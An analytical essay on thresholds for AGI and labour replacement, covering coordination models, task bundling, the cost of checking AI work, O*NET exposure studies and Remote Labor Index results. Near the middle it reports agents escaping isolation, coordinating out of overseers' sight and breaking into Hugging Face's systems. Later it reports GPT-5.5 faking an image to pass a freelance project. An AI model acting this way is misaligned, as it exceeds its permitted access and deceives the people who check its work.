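- Minimal AGI is at least as good as the average person working alone, with a competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78. It does not beat the best person at every task, and its coordination is below 1.
- Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
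- Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but does not beat the best person at every task.
- Superintelligence beats everyone at both tasks and at coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

Firms sell what they produce in two markets. The large one absorbs any amount, while in the small one the price falls to zero at 200 units. People stop working for these firms if they would earn less than the 0.25 they can get outside them.

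| | People only | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Specialists in work, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist's pay | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinators in work, of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 1 | 0 |
| Coordinator's pay | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | – |
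| AI-only firms in the large market | – | 7 copies | 7 copies | one giant firm | one giant firm |

Nobody loses a job to minimal AGI, but specialists' pay falls. A copy in an AI-only firm produces 4.9 units, far fewer than a specialist in a balanced team. But the supply of copies is unlimited, so AI firms expand until the price of a unit falls to their cost of about 0.20. This lower price accounts for nearly all of the pay cut.

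Supercompetent AI would pass any expert-level skill threshold, yet all fourteen people still have work. AI-only firms stay at about seven copies because coordination has not improved. The specialists move to the small market, where they work in two teams of six. The coordinators join AI firms and now earn more than the specialists, because the copies are so productive that a little extra coordination is worth a lot.

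Raising coordination instead has different effects. With supercooperative AI, each copy is only as competent as the average person working alone, but a single AI firm takes over the large market because its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. The specialists keep their jobs in the small market, some in human-only firms of six or seven and some in mixed firms of about nine. Half of the coordinators' work disappears because they offered only coordination.

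The pay cuts are less severe than they look, because pay here is measured relative to the cost of running an AI, and the price of the firms' own product falls too. A specialist's pay buys about 14 units of that product in every column of the table. But specialists can buy less of whatever AI has not made cheaper, which might include housing.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

In the table, people stay employed largely because they will work for very little. Imas and colleagues also consider the case where people can earn 1 outside these firms, which is as much as a copy costs to run. The coordinators are then out of work from the start, and the specialists can lose their jobs in two ways.

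In the first, AI coordinates at 0.96 and its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. In the small market, one mixed firm of people and AI has already replaced the human-only firms. It employs 4.6 specialists at the start (the model allows fractions of a person), 2.4 when AI's skill reaches 3.15, and none at about 3.3. Their pay is 1 throughout.

In the second, AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when an AI-only firm of about eleven copies can produce a unit as cheaply as a human team of six. If coordination improves any further, the human firms close and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero. Pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before the jobs disappear, so it does give some warning here.

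The difference depends on whether firms gain from mixing people and AI. If each is strong where the other is weak, a firm uses both and gradually changes the proportions. If one is both more productive and better at coordination, firms gain less from mixing them, so human firms compete with AI firms and can lose all at once. Imas and colleagues also show that better AI coordination can move an economy from the first pattern to the second, so unemployment rises slowly and then jumps.

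In both cases, the specialists lose their jobs to an AI with less than half their skill in their own field, so the losses come before the AI reaches a threshold set at expert performance.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues chose these formulas to make the example concrete, and they stress that the results are not forecasts. They report no experiment of their own on whether people with complementary skills can outperform AI, but they cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched the output quality of two-person human teams. That result supports the idea that complementary skills are valuable, though it also suggests that AI can sometimes supply the skills a person lacks.

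The most important assumption is probably that there is only one type of AI. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so a team of copies gains nothing from variety, whereas a team of people gains a great deal. If firms could instead rent two types of AI, one with a coder's scores and one with a writer's, neither would beat a human specialist at anything. Together they would reach a competence of 5, as the people do, and each human specialist would be worth exactly one copy. By the paper's formulas, specialists' pay would then fall from 4.15 to 1, rather than to 2.90.

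Real firms can already combine models from different developers or train one model for different roles. How much people's varied skills protect them from being replaced therefore depends on how alike AI systems remain, and a test of a single system can't measure that.

There is better evidence that AI systems do not yet coordinate well. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Toby Ord in which output was proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. These figures probably understate the value of large AI teams, because they don't count the benefit of finishing sooner.

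*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, draws on an existing catalogue of failures from 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. Almost all of the failures fit problems that researchers have long described in human organisations. This is a good reason to treat coordination as a separate capability. But it is little evidence of how long AI will take to improve at coordination, and the recent history of AI gives no reason to expect a long wait.

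### Jobs that are hard to take apart

AI may also fail to replace a worker because the tasks in a job are hard to separate. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that employers pay for jobs rather than tasks. When a job is a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply hand one task to AI and leave the worker with a narrower role. Employment then falls if customers don't buy much more when the product gets cheaper. When a job is a strong bundle, splitting the tasks is too costly, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing anyone.

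According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance's summary of a talk by Garicano, tasks may belong together because someone has to do them at the same moment, because doing one provides knowledge needed for another, or because an employer can judge only the combined result. For example, a radiologist reads scans but also talks to patients, advises surgeons and decides hard cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet radiology is now hiring at record levels.

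In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the more everyday example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe.

When AI takes over one task in a job with several tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A worker who spends two hours on each task produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If an AI does one task at a quality of 1, half as well as the worker did, the worker has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and output rises to 1 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 19. Automating the task pays if the AI is cheap enough,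 even though the AI is worse at it than the worker.

An AI that matched the worker's original quality on all four tasks would produce 16 alone. If it did only two of them, leaving the worker four hours for each of the others, the result would be 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Gans and Goldfarb show that partial automation can raise a worker's income in this way. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once after a long period of automating none, even if AI improves smoothly.

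*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the order in which people do their work. AI saves more when it can do several steps in a row, so improving it at one step may achieve little until it is good enough at the steps on either side. Counting automatable tasks would miss this, because two jobs could have the same number of them, consecutive in one job and scattered through the day in the other.

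Strong bundles of tasks don't protect every worker. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. A law partner who needs to understand every contract might review each one with AI instead of asking a junior colleague. Firms can also change the bundles by regrouping tasks into new jobs, as *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) emphasises.

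The bundling argument is strongest against AI that can do only part of a job. If one system could read the scan, talk to the patient and advise the surgeon, a hospital wouldn't need to separate those tasks before automating them. People might still be needed to exercise authority. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* notes that organisations also have to decide who is in charge and settle conflicts, and that even if AI can help with this, it can't necessarily replace the people who do it.

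### Output that somebody has to check

Even an AI that can do a whole job may not save much money if the employer can't trust its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and AI improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience.

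The lawyer in the earlier example charges $100 an hour, or $25 a contract. If an AI reviews a contract for $1 but the lawyer needs 12 minutes to check its work, the total is $21. Making the AI free would save only one more dollar, and making it better than any lawyer would save nothing unless the client could tell that it was better and safely skip the check.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones:

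| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The need to check AI's work may explain why people first adopted it for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. As AI takes on longer and more important work, checking becomes the limiting factor. The problem may get worse over time, since firms that stop hiring junior workers will later have fewer experienced people who can check the work.

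People may lose their jobs even where checking is expensive, because a firm can skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues argue that this will often be profitable for the firm, while other people bear much of the risk. AI could then perform a large share of an economy's work without doing it at acceptable quality, so the performed share would exceed the feasible share. Using AI to check AI may not help enough, because systems with the same blind spots can approve each other's mistakes.

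Checking AI's output is a bigger obstacle to replacing workers in some kinds of work than in others. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whereas a business strategy may take years to prove wrong. I find the argument convincing for work that is hard to check, though it would weaken if AI made its output much easier for people to check.

### What the thresholds leave out

Neither kind of definition easily accounts for coordination. A skill threshold usually tests one system at a time, so it doesn't measure what a thousand copies could do together. Counting replaceable tasks doesn't solve the problem, as another example from Imas and colleagues shows. In the example, AI is twice as productive as people at every one of 100 tasks. It costs 1 to run, while people will work for 0.6, so the AI is cheaper per unit of output at every task and the feasible share appears to be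 100%.

People nevertheless keep jobs in this example as long as

0.5 + (0.95 − c) × log(1+m) > 0.6

Here 0.5 is a person's productivity relative to the AI's, 0.95 is human coordination, c is the AI's coordination, and m is the best size for an AI-only firm. At c = 0.80 the left side is about 0.64, so firms still hire people. The left side falls below 0.6 when c reaches about 0.88, and the last people then lose their jobs, even though the number of tasks at which AI is better or cheaper has not changed.

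Imas and colleagues propose measuring coordination by testing how output grows with the number of identical copies while holding each copy's computing power fixed. They also want firms to report spending on AI alongside their payroll. A threshold based on the total work AI can replace could account for coordination if it counted what whole AI organisations can produce, but that would be far harder to test than one agent's performance on a list of tasks.

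Autonomy also matters, separately from skill. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, summarises a model by Ide and Talamàs in which workers pass problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. In this model, AI that can pursue projects alone raises total output more than AI that can only assist, but it mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people. Less knowledgeable workers benefit from AI that can only assist.

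In these models, employment is a poor early signal of disruption. Minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30% but eliminates no jobs, and in the sudden case all twelve specialists keep their jobs until the human firms close. Pay is a better signal as long as workers earn more than they could elsewhere and employers adjust wages quickly. When wages adjust slowly, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, job losses can come before pay cuts.

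Coordination also matters for strategic danger, which the model does not cover. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, since the agents were acting on false shared beliefs instead of doing their assigned work. But hundreds of agents still acted together. Agents that coordinate too unreliably for a business may coordinate well enough for a cyberattack, and neither testing a single agent against experts nor counting replaceable jobs would detect that ability.

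## Occupational task data and exposure studies

Any count of replaceable work starts from a list of the work people do. For the United States, most researchers take the list from O\*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It has about 18,800 task statements covering 923 occupations, roughly 20 per occupation. Researchers judge how far AI could affect each task, average the results for each occupation, and then add up the occupations using official figures on jobs and pay. The total depends heavily on how they do each step.

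### How O\*NET describes a job

Each statement in O\*NET's *Task Statements* belongs to exactly one occupation. Casino cage workers, for example, cash checks and process credit card advances, while online merchants email customers to confirm their orders. Workers rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if at least 67% of them consider it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are "supplemental", and some studies give them half the weight of core tasks.

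The Department of Labor collects data on about 200 occupations a year, mainly through questionnaires given to workers at randomly sampled workplaces. At that rate, a full round takes four to five years. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, so most of the ratings in that release are older.

The samples are small. Under the survey plan for 2024 to 2027, O\*NET staff can consider stopping once at least 15 workers in an occupation have answered each of three questionnaires, although the target is 20. The plan also called for contacting more workplaces because response rates had fallen. For rare or new occupations, the staff recruit experts instead. The staff aim to distinguish between occupations, but not necessarily to capture every difference between industries, so bookkeepers at a hospital and a building firm share one task list.

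O\*NET doesn't count workers, but its codes follow the federal occupational classification, so researchers can match each task list to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment and wage figures. Those figures mostly leave out the self-employed. They also give pay for whole occupations rather than for individual tasks, such as a lawyer's contract review. Studies therefore have to assume how much each task is worth, usually that all tasks in a job are worth the same or that core tasks are worth twice as much as others.

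The review *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that few other countries have databases this detailed. Researchers often apply American task lists abroad, which is a problem for Karnofsky's labour threshold because it covers jobs worldwide. An American clerk's task list may poorly describe a clerk's work in Lagos.

### *GPTs are GPTs*

The most influential exposure study is now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have borrowed its method and still use its scores. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering quality. They considered quality equal if whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task got one of three main labels:

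- E0, no exposure: a model would not halve the time, or would make the work worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a model could halve the time through an ordinary chat window.
- E2, exposure with added software: a model alone could not halve the time, but someone could build software around it that would.

The raters used a separate label for tasks that needed image capabilities, which was merged with E2 in the analysis. They had in mind the models of early 2023, which could handle only text and code.

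Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the rubric. The researchers labelled clearly physical activities, and contractors experienced in reviewing model outputs labelled most of the rest. The humans mostly rated general work activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino workers, who have to hand over cash, and online merchants, who never meet a customer. GPT-4, by contrast, rated every task together with its occupation.

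The humans and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure 80.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks. Their ratings had a weak correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally, so they agreed much better on which tasks a model might ever help with than on which tasks it could already speed up.

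Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three measures of exposure. α counts only E1 tasks, β also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and ζ counts both at full weight. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its exposure is 20% under α, 40% under β and 60% under ζ. AI therefore affects at least half of this job only under ζ, which gives full weight to tasks that depend on software that may not exist yet.

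The same choice changed the national results, shown here for the human ratings:

| | α: E1 only | β: half credit for E2 | ζ: full credit for E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks exposed | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Occupations with at least half their tasks exposed | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| Workers in such occupations | 3% | 19% | 49% |

In the best-known findings, which use β, 19% of workers had at least half their tasks exposed and about 80% had at least a tenth exposed. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 puts the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected at 1.8% for models with simple interfaces, and at just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

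Exposure was higher in better-paid jobs. Under β, it averaged 6% in occupations that need little preparation, such as dishwashing, and 47% in those that typically need a bachelor's degree. The raters differed most at the top of the scale. Under ζ, the humans labelled 15 occupations fully exposed and GPT-4 labelled 86.

These percentages don't measure the share of work that AI can replace, because a task counts as exposed if a model can cut the time it takes by at least 50%. If the cut is exactly 50%, an occupation with half its tasks exposed could save a quarter of its hours (assuming the tasks take equal time), and a fully exposed occupation could save half. The true saving could be larger because 50% is the minimum. Eloundou and colleagues found that software could usually do the core part or nearly all of the work in tasks above this threshold, but they also expected real savings to fall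 short of their estimates.

### Patents, abilities and skills

Other researchers have tried to measure exposure without asking anyone to imagine what AI could do. Michael Webb looked for verb-noun pairs that appear in both patents and task descriptions. If many AI patents describe "detecting defects", an inspector whose job includes detecting defects gets a high exposure score. This method has the advantage of relying on actual inventions, but companies patent many things that never work well enough to sell, and a language model can learn to write a legal brief without anyone patenting that ability.

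Edward Felten and colleagues matched AI to abilities instead. Online raters judged how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to human abilities, such as oral comprehension. An occupation's score then depends on how much it uses each ability. This is the exposure measure closest to an individual-skill threshold, and it resembles the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues with job data added. The job data are less direct than for tasks, because O\*NET has occupational analysts rate the abilities each job needs instead of asking workers. An occupation can also require someone to use an ability in person even if AI has that ability. For example, a court may need an interpreter to be present even though a translation program can also work with language.

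MIT's 2025 Iceberg Index matches AI tools' skills to the skills that occupations use and weights the overlap by wages. Its headline figure, 11.7%, is a share of wage value, though it is easy to misread as the share of workers whom AI could replace.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI to do them through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. Firefighters score very low on this measure, but slightly above the median occupation on Eloundou and colleagues' α. Only 11% of firefighters' tasks are directly exposed, so an occupation could score above the median in 2023 with little exposure.

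Other measures count the tasks people actually use AI for. In an older approach, which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made famous in 2013, experts judged some occupations and a statistical model estimated the rest.

### How well the measures agree

Measures designed with language models in mind mostly agree about which occupations are more exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between language-model exposure and ability-based scores. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), an index built from the ratings of nine language models correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of exposure to generative AI. It agreed equally well with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings and their GPT-4 ratings, which is some evidence that the index doesn't just reflect biases that language models share.

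*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined five sources into a corrected exposure score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings by individual language models but only 0.07 with Webb's patent score. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) found negative correlations between its index and several that predate language models, including Frey and Osborne's. A forecaster who relied on one of the older indices would have expected AI to affect quite different workers.

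Exposure measures can rank occupations similarly and still differ widely on how much work is exposed. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading AI models the same tasks and the same rubric, essentially that of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. This is a serious problem for a threshold set at half of all tasks, because one rater could put the economy past it while another put it far below.

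*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) is the most thorough recent update. It used seven open-weight models to rate how exposed 18,796 tasks are to a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. Each model received relevant news, research and facts about the occupation's working conditions. It also had to split each task into parts and label the task by its most time-consuming part, which stops it from labeling a physical examination "exposed" because the doctor writes a short note afterwards.

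Mouchel and colleagues then weighted tasks by estimated working time. They released one version of the index that gives the seven models equal weight and another that weights them to fit data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need added software or vision | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
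|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| One half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Based on the 2023 ratings alone, the exposed share of workers ranges from about 4% to 57%. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence about AI can settle how much credit to give for software, because that depends on what the index is for. This seems correct for software nobody has built. Once a company builds it, the question becomes factual, and much of what was hypothetical in 2023 is now on sale.

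The new ratings raise direct exposure less than one might expect after three years of rapid progress. This may be partly because the seven raters are small models judging what much larger ones can do, and the version fitted to Claude use puts half its weight on the most conservative rater. The instructions also reduced exposure on the equal-weight index, which put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 without the background material and the step of splitting up each task, and 39.0 million with them.

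The exposure scores of some occupations changed a lot in the version fitted to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The version's ranking of occupations still correlated at 0.91 with the 2023 ranking, but the correlation fell to about 0.54 when added software was given no credit, so the ranking also depends on how added software is counted.

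### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose, finally, that everyone agrees on what AI can do. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | $40,000 | $2.0 million | 60% |
| Engineers | 10 | $160,000 | $1.6 million | 80% |
| Carers | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 10% |

If the three occupations count equally, AI can do (60% + 80% + 10%) / 3 = 50% of tasks. If they are weighted by number of workers, it can do 0.50 × 60% + 0.10 × 80% + 0.40 × 10% = 42%. If they are weighted by total pay, it can do ($1.2 million + $1.28 million + $0.12 million) / $4.8 million = 54%. The pay-weighted figure is higher than the worker-weighted one because the engineers are a tenth of the workers but receive a third of the pay.

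Many studies don't average at all. They count a job as affected once AI can do some minimum share of its tasks, which gives another set of answers:

| | By occupation | By workers | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks | 50% | 42% | 54% |
| Jobs where AI can do at least 50% of tasks | 67% | 60% | 75% |
| Jobs where AI can do at least 75% of tasks | 33% | 10% | 33% |

Estimates of how much work the same AI can do in the same economy can therefore range from 10% to 75%. People could honestly claim or deny that AI had passed a 50% threshold, whichever they preferred.

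Averaging by occupation is the hardest of these choices to defend. If a statistician split the carers into "home carers" and "hospital carers", the average would drop from 50% to 40%, even though the same people would be doing the same work. Weighting by workers or by pay avoids this problem, and each has a sensible purpose.

The weights given to tasks within an occupation can matter just as much. If the 60% of tasks that AI can do for clerks take up only 40% of their time, the pay-weighted total falls from 54% to 46%. An employer might also be paying an engineer $160,000 mostly for the fifth of the tasks that AI can't do.

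### What exposure leaves out

An exposure score doesn't account for the price of AI, so the lawyer in the earlier example would count as exposed even to an AI that costs more per contract than the lawyer does. The score is also a poor measure of reliability, because although the rubric requires equal quality, the raters imagine a typical result and don't see an error that occurs once in 200 contracts. Eloundou and colleagues noted that a model's usefulness to lawyers depends on whether they can trust its output without checking the original documents.

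A high exposure score does not show whether AI would replace a worker or assist one. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 indices across 207 occupations and found that 62% of the variation reflected AI's general relevance to mental work. A second, smaller dimension separated measures of augmentation from measures of substitution. An index designed to capture augmentation correlated at 0.85 with Eloundou and colleagues' broadest measure but at only 0.21 with α. Switching from α to the broadest measure may therefore change the kind of effect a researcher counts, as well as increase the amount.

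Rating tasks one at a time also ignores the links between them, which the bundling and chaining arguments are about. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations don't break down into separate tasks. Mouchel and colleagues split each task into parts, which helps within a task but doesn't capture how one task depends on another.

O\*NET's survey method almost guarantees that new work is missing, because a job has to exist before anyone can survey the people doing it. O\*NET does collect emerging tasks, and the August 2026 release added or updated them for 49 occupations.

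Physical work needs its own measure of exposure. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that exposure to robots is negatively correlated with exposure to language models. The carers in the example look safe largely because a chatbot can't lift a patient. Mouchel and colleagues warn against treating low scores in physical jobs as evidence that the work is safe from change, because their news and research sources cover office work much better.

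Exposure scores are also of little use for judging whether AI has passed a skill threshold. A task gets the top score once AI can halve the time it takes, so an AI that makes an average security analyst twice as fast would get the same score as one that finds flaws no human analyst could find. This makes exposure scores a poor warning of strategic danger.

### From a ranking to a threshold

Defenders of exposure studies can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns a use the scores weren't designed for. The scores were meant to show which occupations AI is more likely to affect, so that economists could compare more and less exposed occupations, not to forecast job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt language models, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* stresses that researchers are careful not to tie exposure directly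 to employment outcomes. But according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), other people often drop these warnings when they reuse the scores.

The reply works for broad comparisons. Nearly every recent index ranks paralegals as more exposed than roofers, and a government deciding where to look first for disruption doesn't need to know whether the paralegals' score is 0.5 or 0.9. The reply works less well for finer comparisons. Yin and colleagues found that changing the AI rater could turn a statistically significant negative estimate of the effect on counties into an insignificant positive one. A ranking also can't show that AI has reached a threshold such as half of all work, because it gives only the order of occupations, not how much of their work AI can do.

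To become an aggregate-substitution threshold, exposure data would need four additions.

A definition based on the share of tasks AI can do should use a task list from a fixed year. In a research agenda for economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal note that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. A task list that was updated over time would hide a change of that size. O\*NET numbers its releases, so a definition could name one, and it should also name the wage data. Mouchel and colleagues combined a 2026 task list with employment figures from May 2021, which is fine for comparing occupations but less suitable for a threshold where a few percentage points might decide the result.

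The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a definition under which AI can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. If jobs count equally and AI can do nothing in the other 20%, that comes to 64% of all tasks. But the definition doesn't specify whether "jobs" means occupations or workers, or how much time the tasks take. To predict lost income, it is probably best to weight tasks by working time within each occupation and occupations by pay, and to report the result weighted by number of workers as well.

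The quality standard for AI should be finished work that the employer would accept from the person now doing the job, with a stated limit on serious errors. Halving the time a worker spends on a task is too weak a test of whether AI can replace the worker. Wherever possible, raters should also judge samples of real work rather than one-line descriptions. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues for a step in this direction, though its evidence is news articles, academic papers and survey data about workplaces, not samples of work.

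A cost test should include more than the price of running the model. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) includes hardware, software, deployment, monitoring, maintenance and integration, and an employer would also have to add the time people spend checking the output. Acemoglu's low estimate shows how much cost can matter, since he counted only 23% of exposed tasks.

In the three-occupation economy, suppose AI can do 80% of the engineers' tasks but costs more than an engineer on half of those tasks, because another engineer has to check the results. The pay-weighted share then drops from 54% to 41%. If checking later became cheap, the economy would cross the 50% line even if the AI's abilities had not improved.

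## Tests of AI on paid work

Raters in exposure studies have to imagine how AI would handle a task. Giving AI the actual work and comparing its result with a professional's takes more time and money but removes much of the guesswork. Results vary widely between tests, even for models from the same year. These models can outdo world experts on well-defined problems, but most of the finished products they deliver would not satisfy a paying client.

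### Against the best people

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed within a day.

In July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

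The results in physics are closer to paid work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

AI therefore does this kind of calculation better and far more cheaply than people do, so such calculations belong in the feasible share. But a physicist first had to decide which ones were worth doing and state them precisely.

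Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer, a threshold based on individual skill. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief and price.

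To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. The researchers paid them an average of $41 per project for 550 past projects. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects.

Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the product a professional delivered. In one project, the client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. In another, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

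Human evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a product could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's product at least as good as the professional's.

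Three people evaluate each product and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. But almost all products fail, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of them at random would still agree 94% of the time. The reported agreement is therefore little evidence that evaluators agree on the few products that pass. The *Remote Labor Index* page in the research organisation Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks labels the test "Not enough info".

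Scores have risen quickly from a very low start. The number of passes here follows from the published rates.

| System | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a best score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was complete. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240, so this figure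 probably includes the missing projects.

If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 passes would be consistent with a true rate plausibly between about 12% and 21%, still well above Manus's score. That range is probably too low for late 2026, because Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since the test.

Part of the increase comes from giving the models more resources. At launch, Scale Labs allowed each agent up to $30 a project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, and $150 for Fable 5, because its higher prices would otherwise have stopped it before it finished many projects. The newer models also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. A test of what AI can do should allow these resources, but they make the increase a poor measure of how much the models alone improved.

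Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge ranked the models well, but its scores for two newer ones, 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, were two to three times as high as those from human evaluators.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it to notice the fake, and AI agents are still weak at using such software. A client faces the checking problem that Catalini and colleagues describe, because the parts of the work that are easiest to look at may be the least informative.

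### What the score is worth to a client

A high automation rate doesn't guarantee large savings. Suppose a client has four projects for which freelancers charge $100, $200, $300 and $1,400. AI can do the $200 project for $10 and the $300 project for $50, but fails at the other two.

- AI passes 2 of 4 projects, an automation rate of 50%.
- Those projects account for $500 of the $2,000 that freelancers would charge, or 25%.
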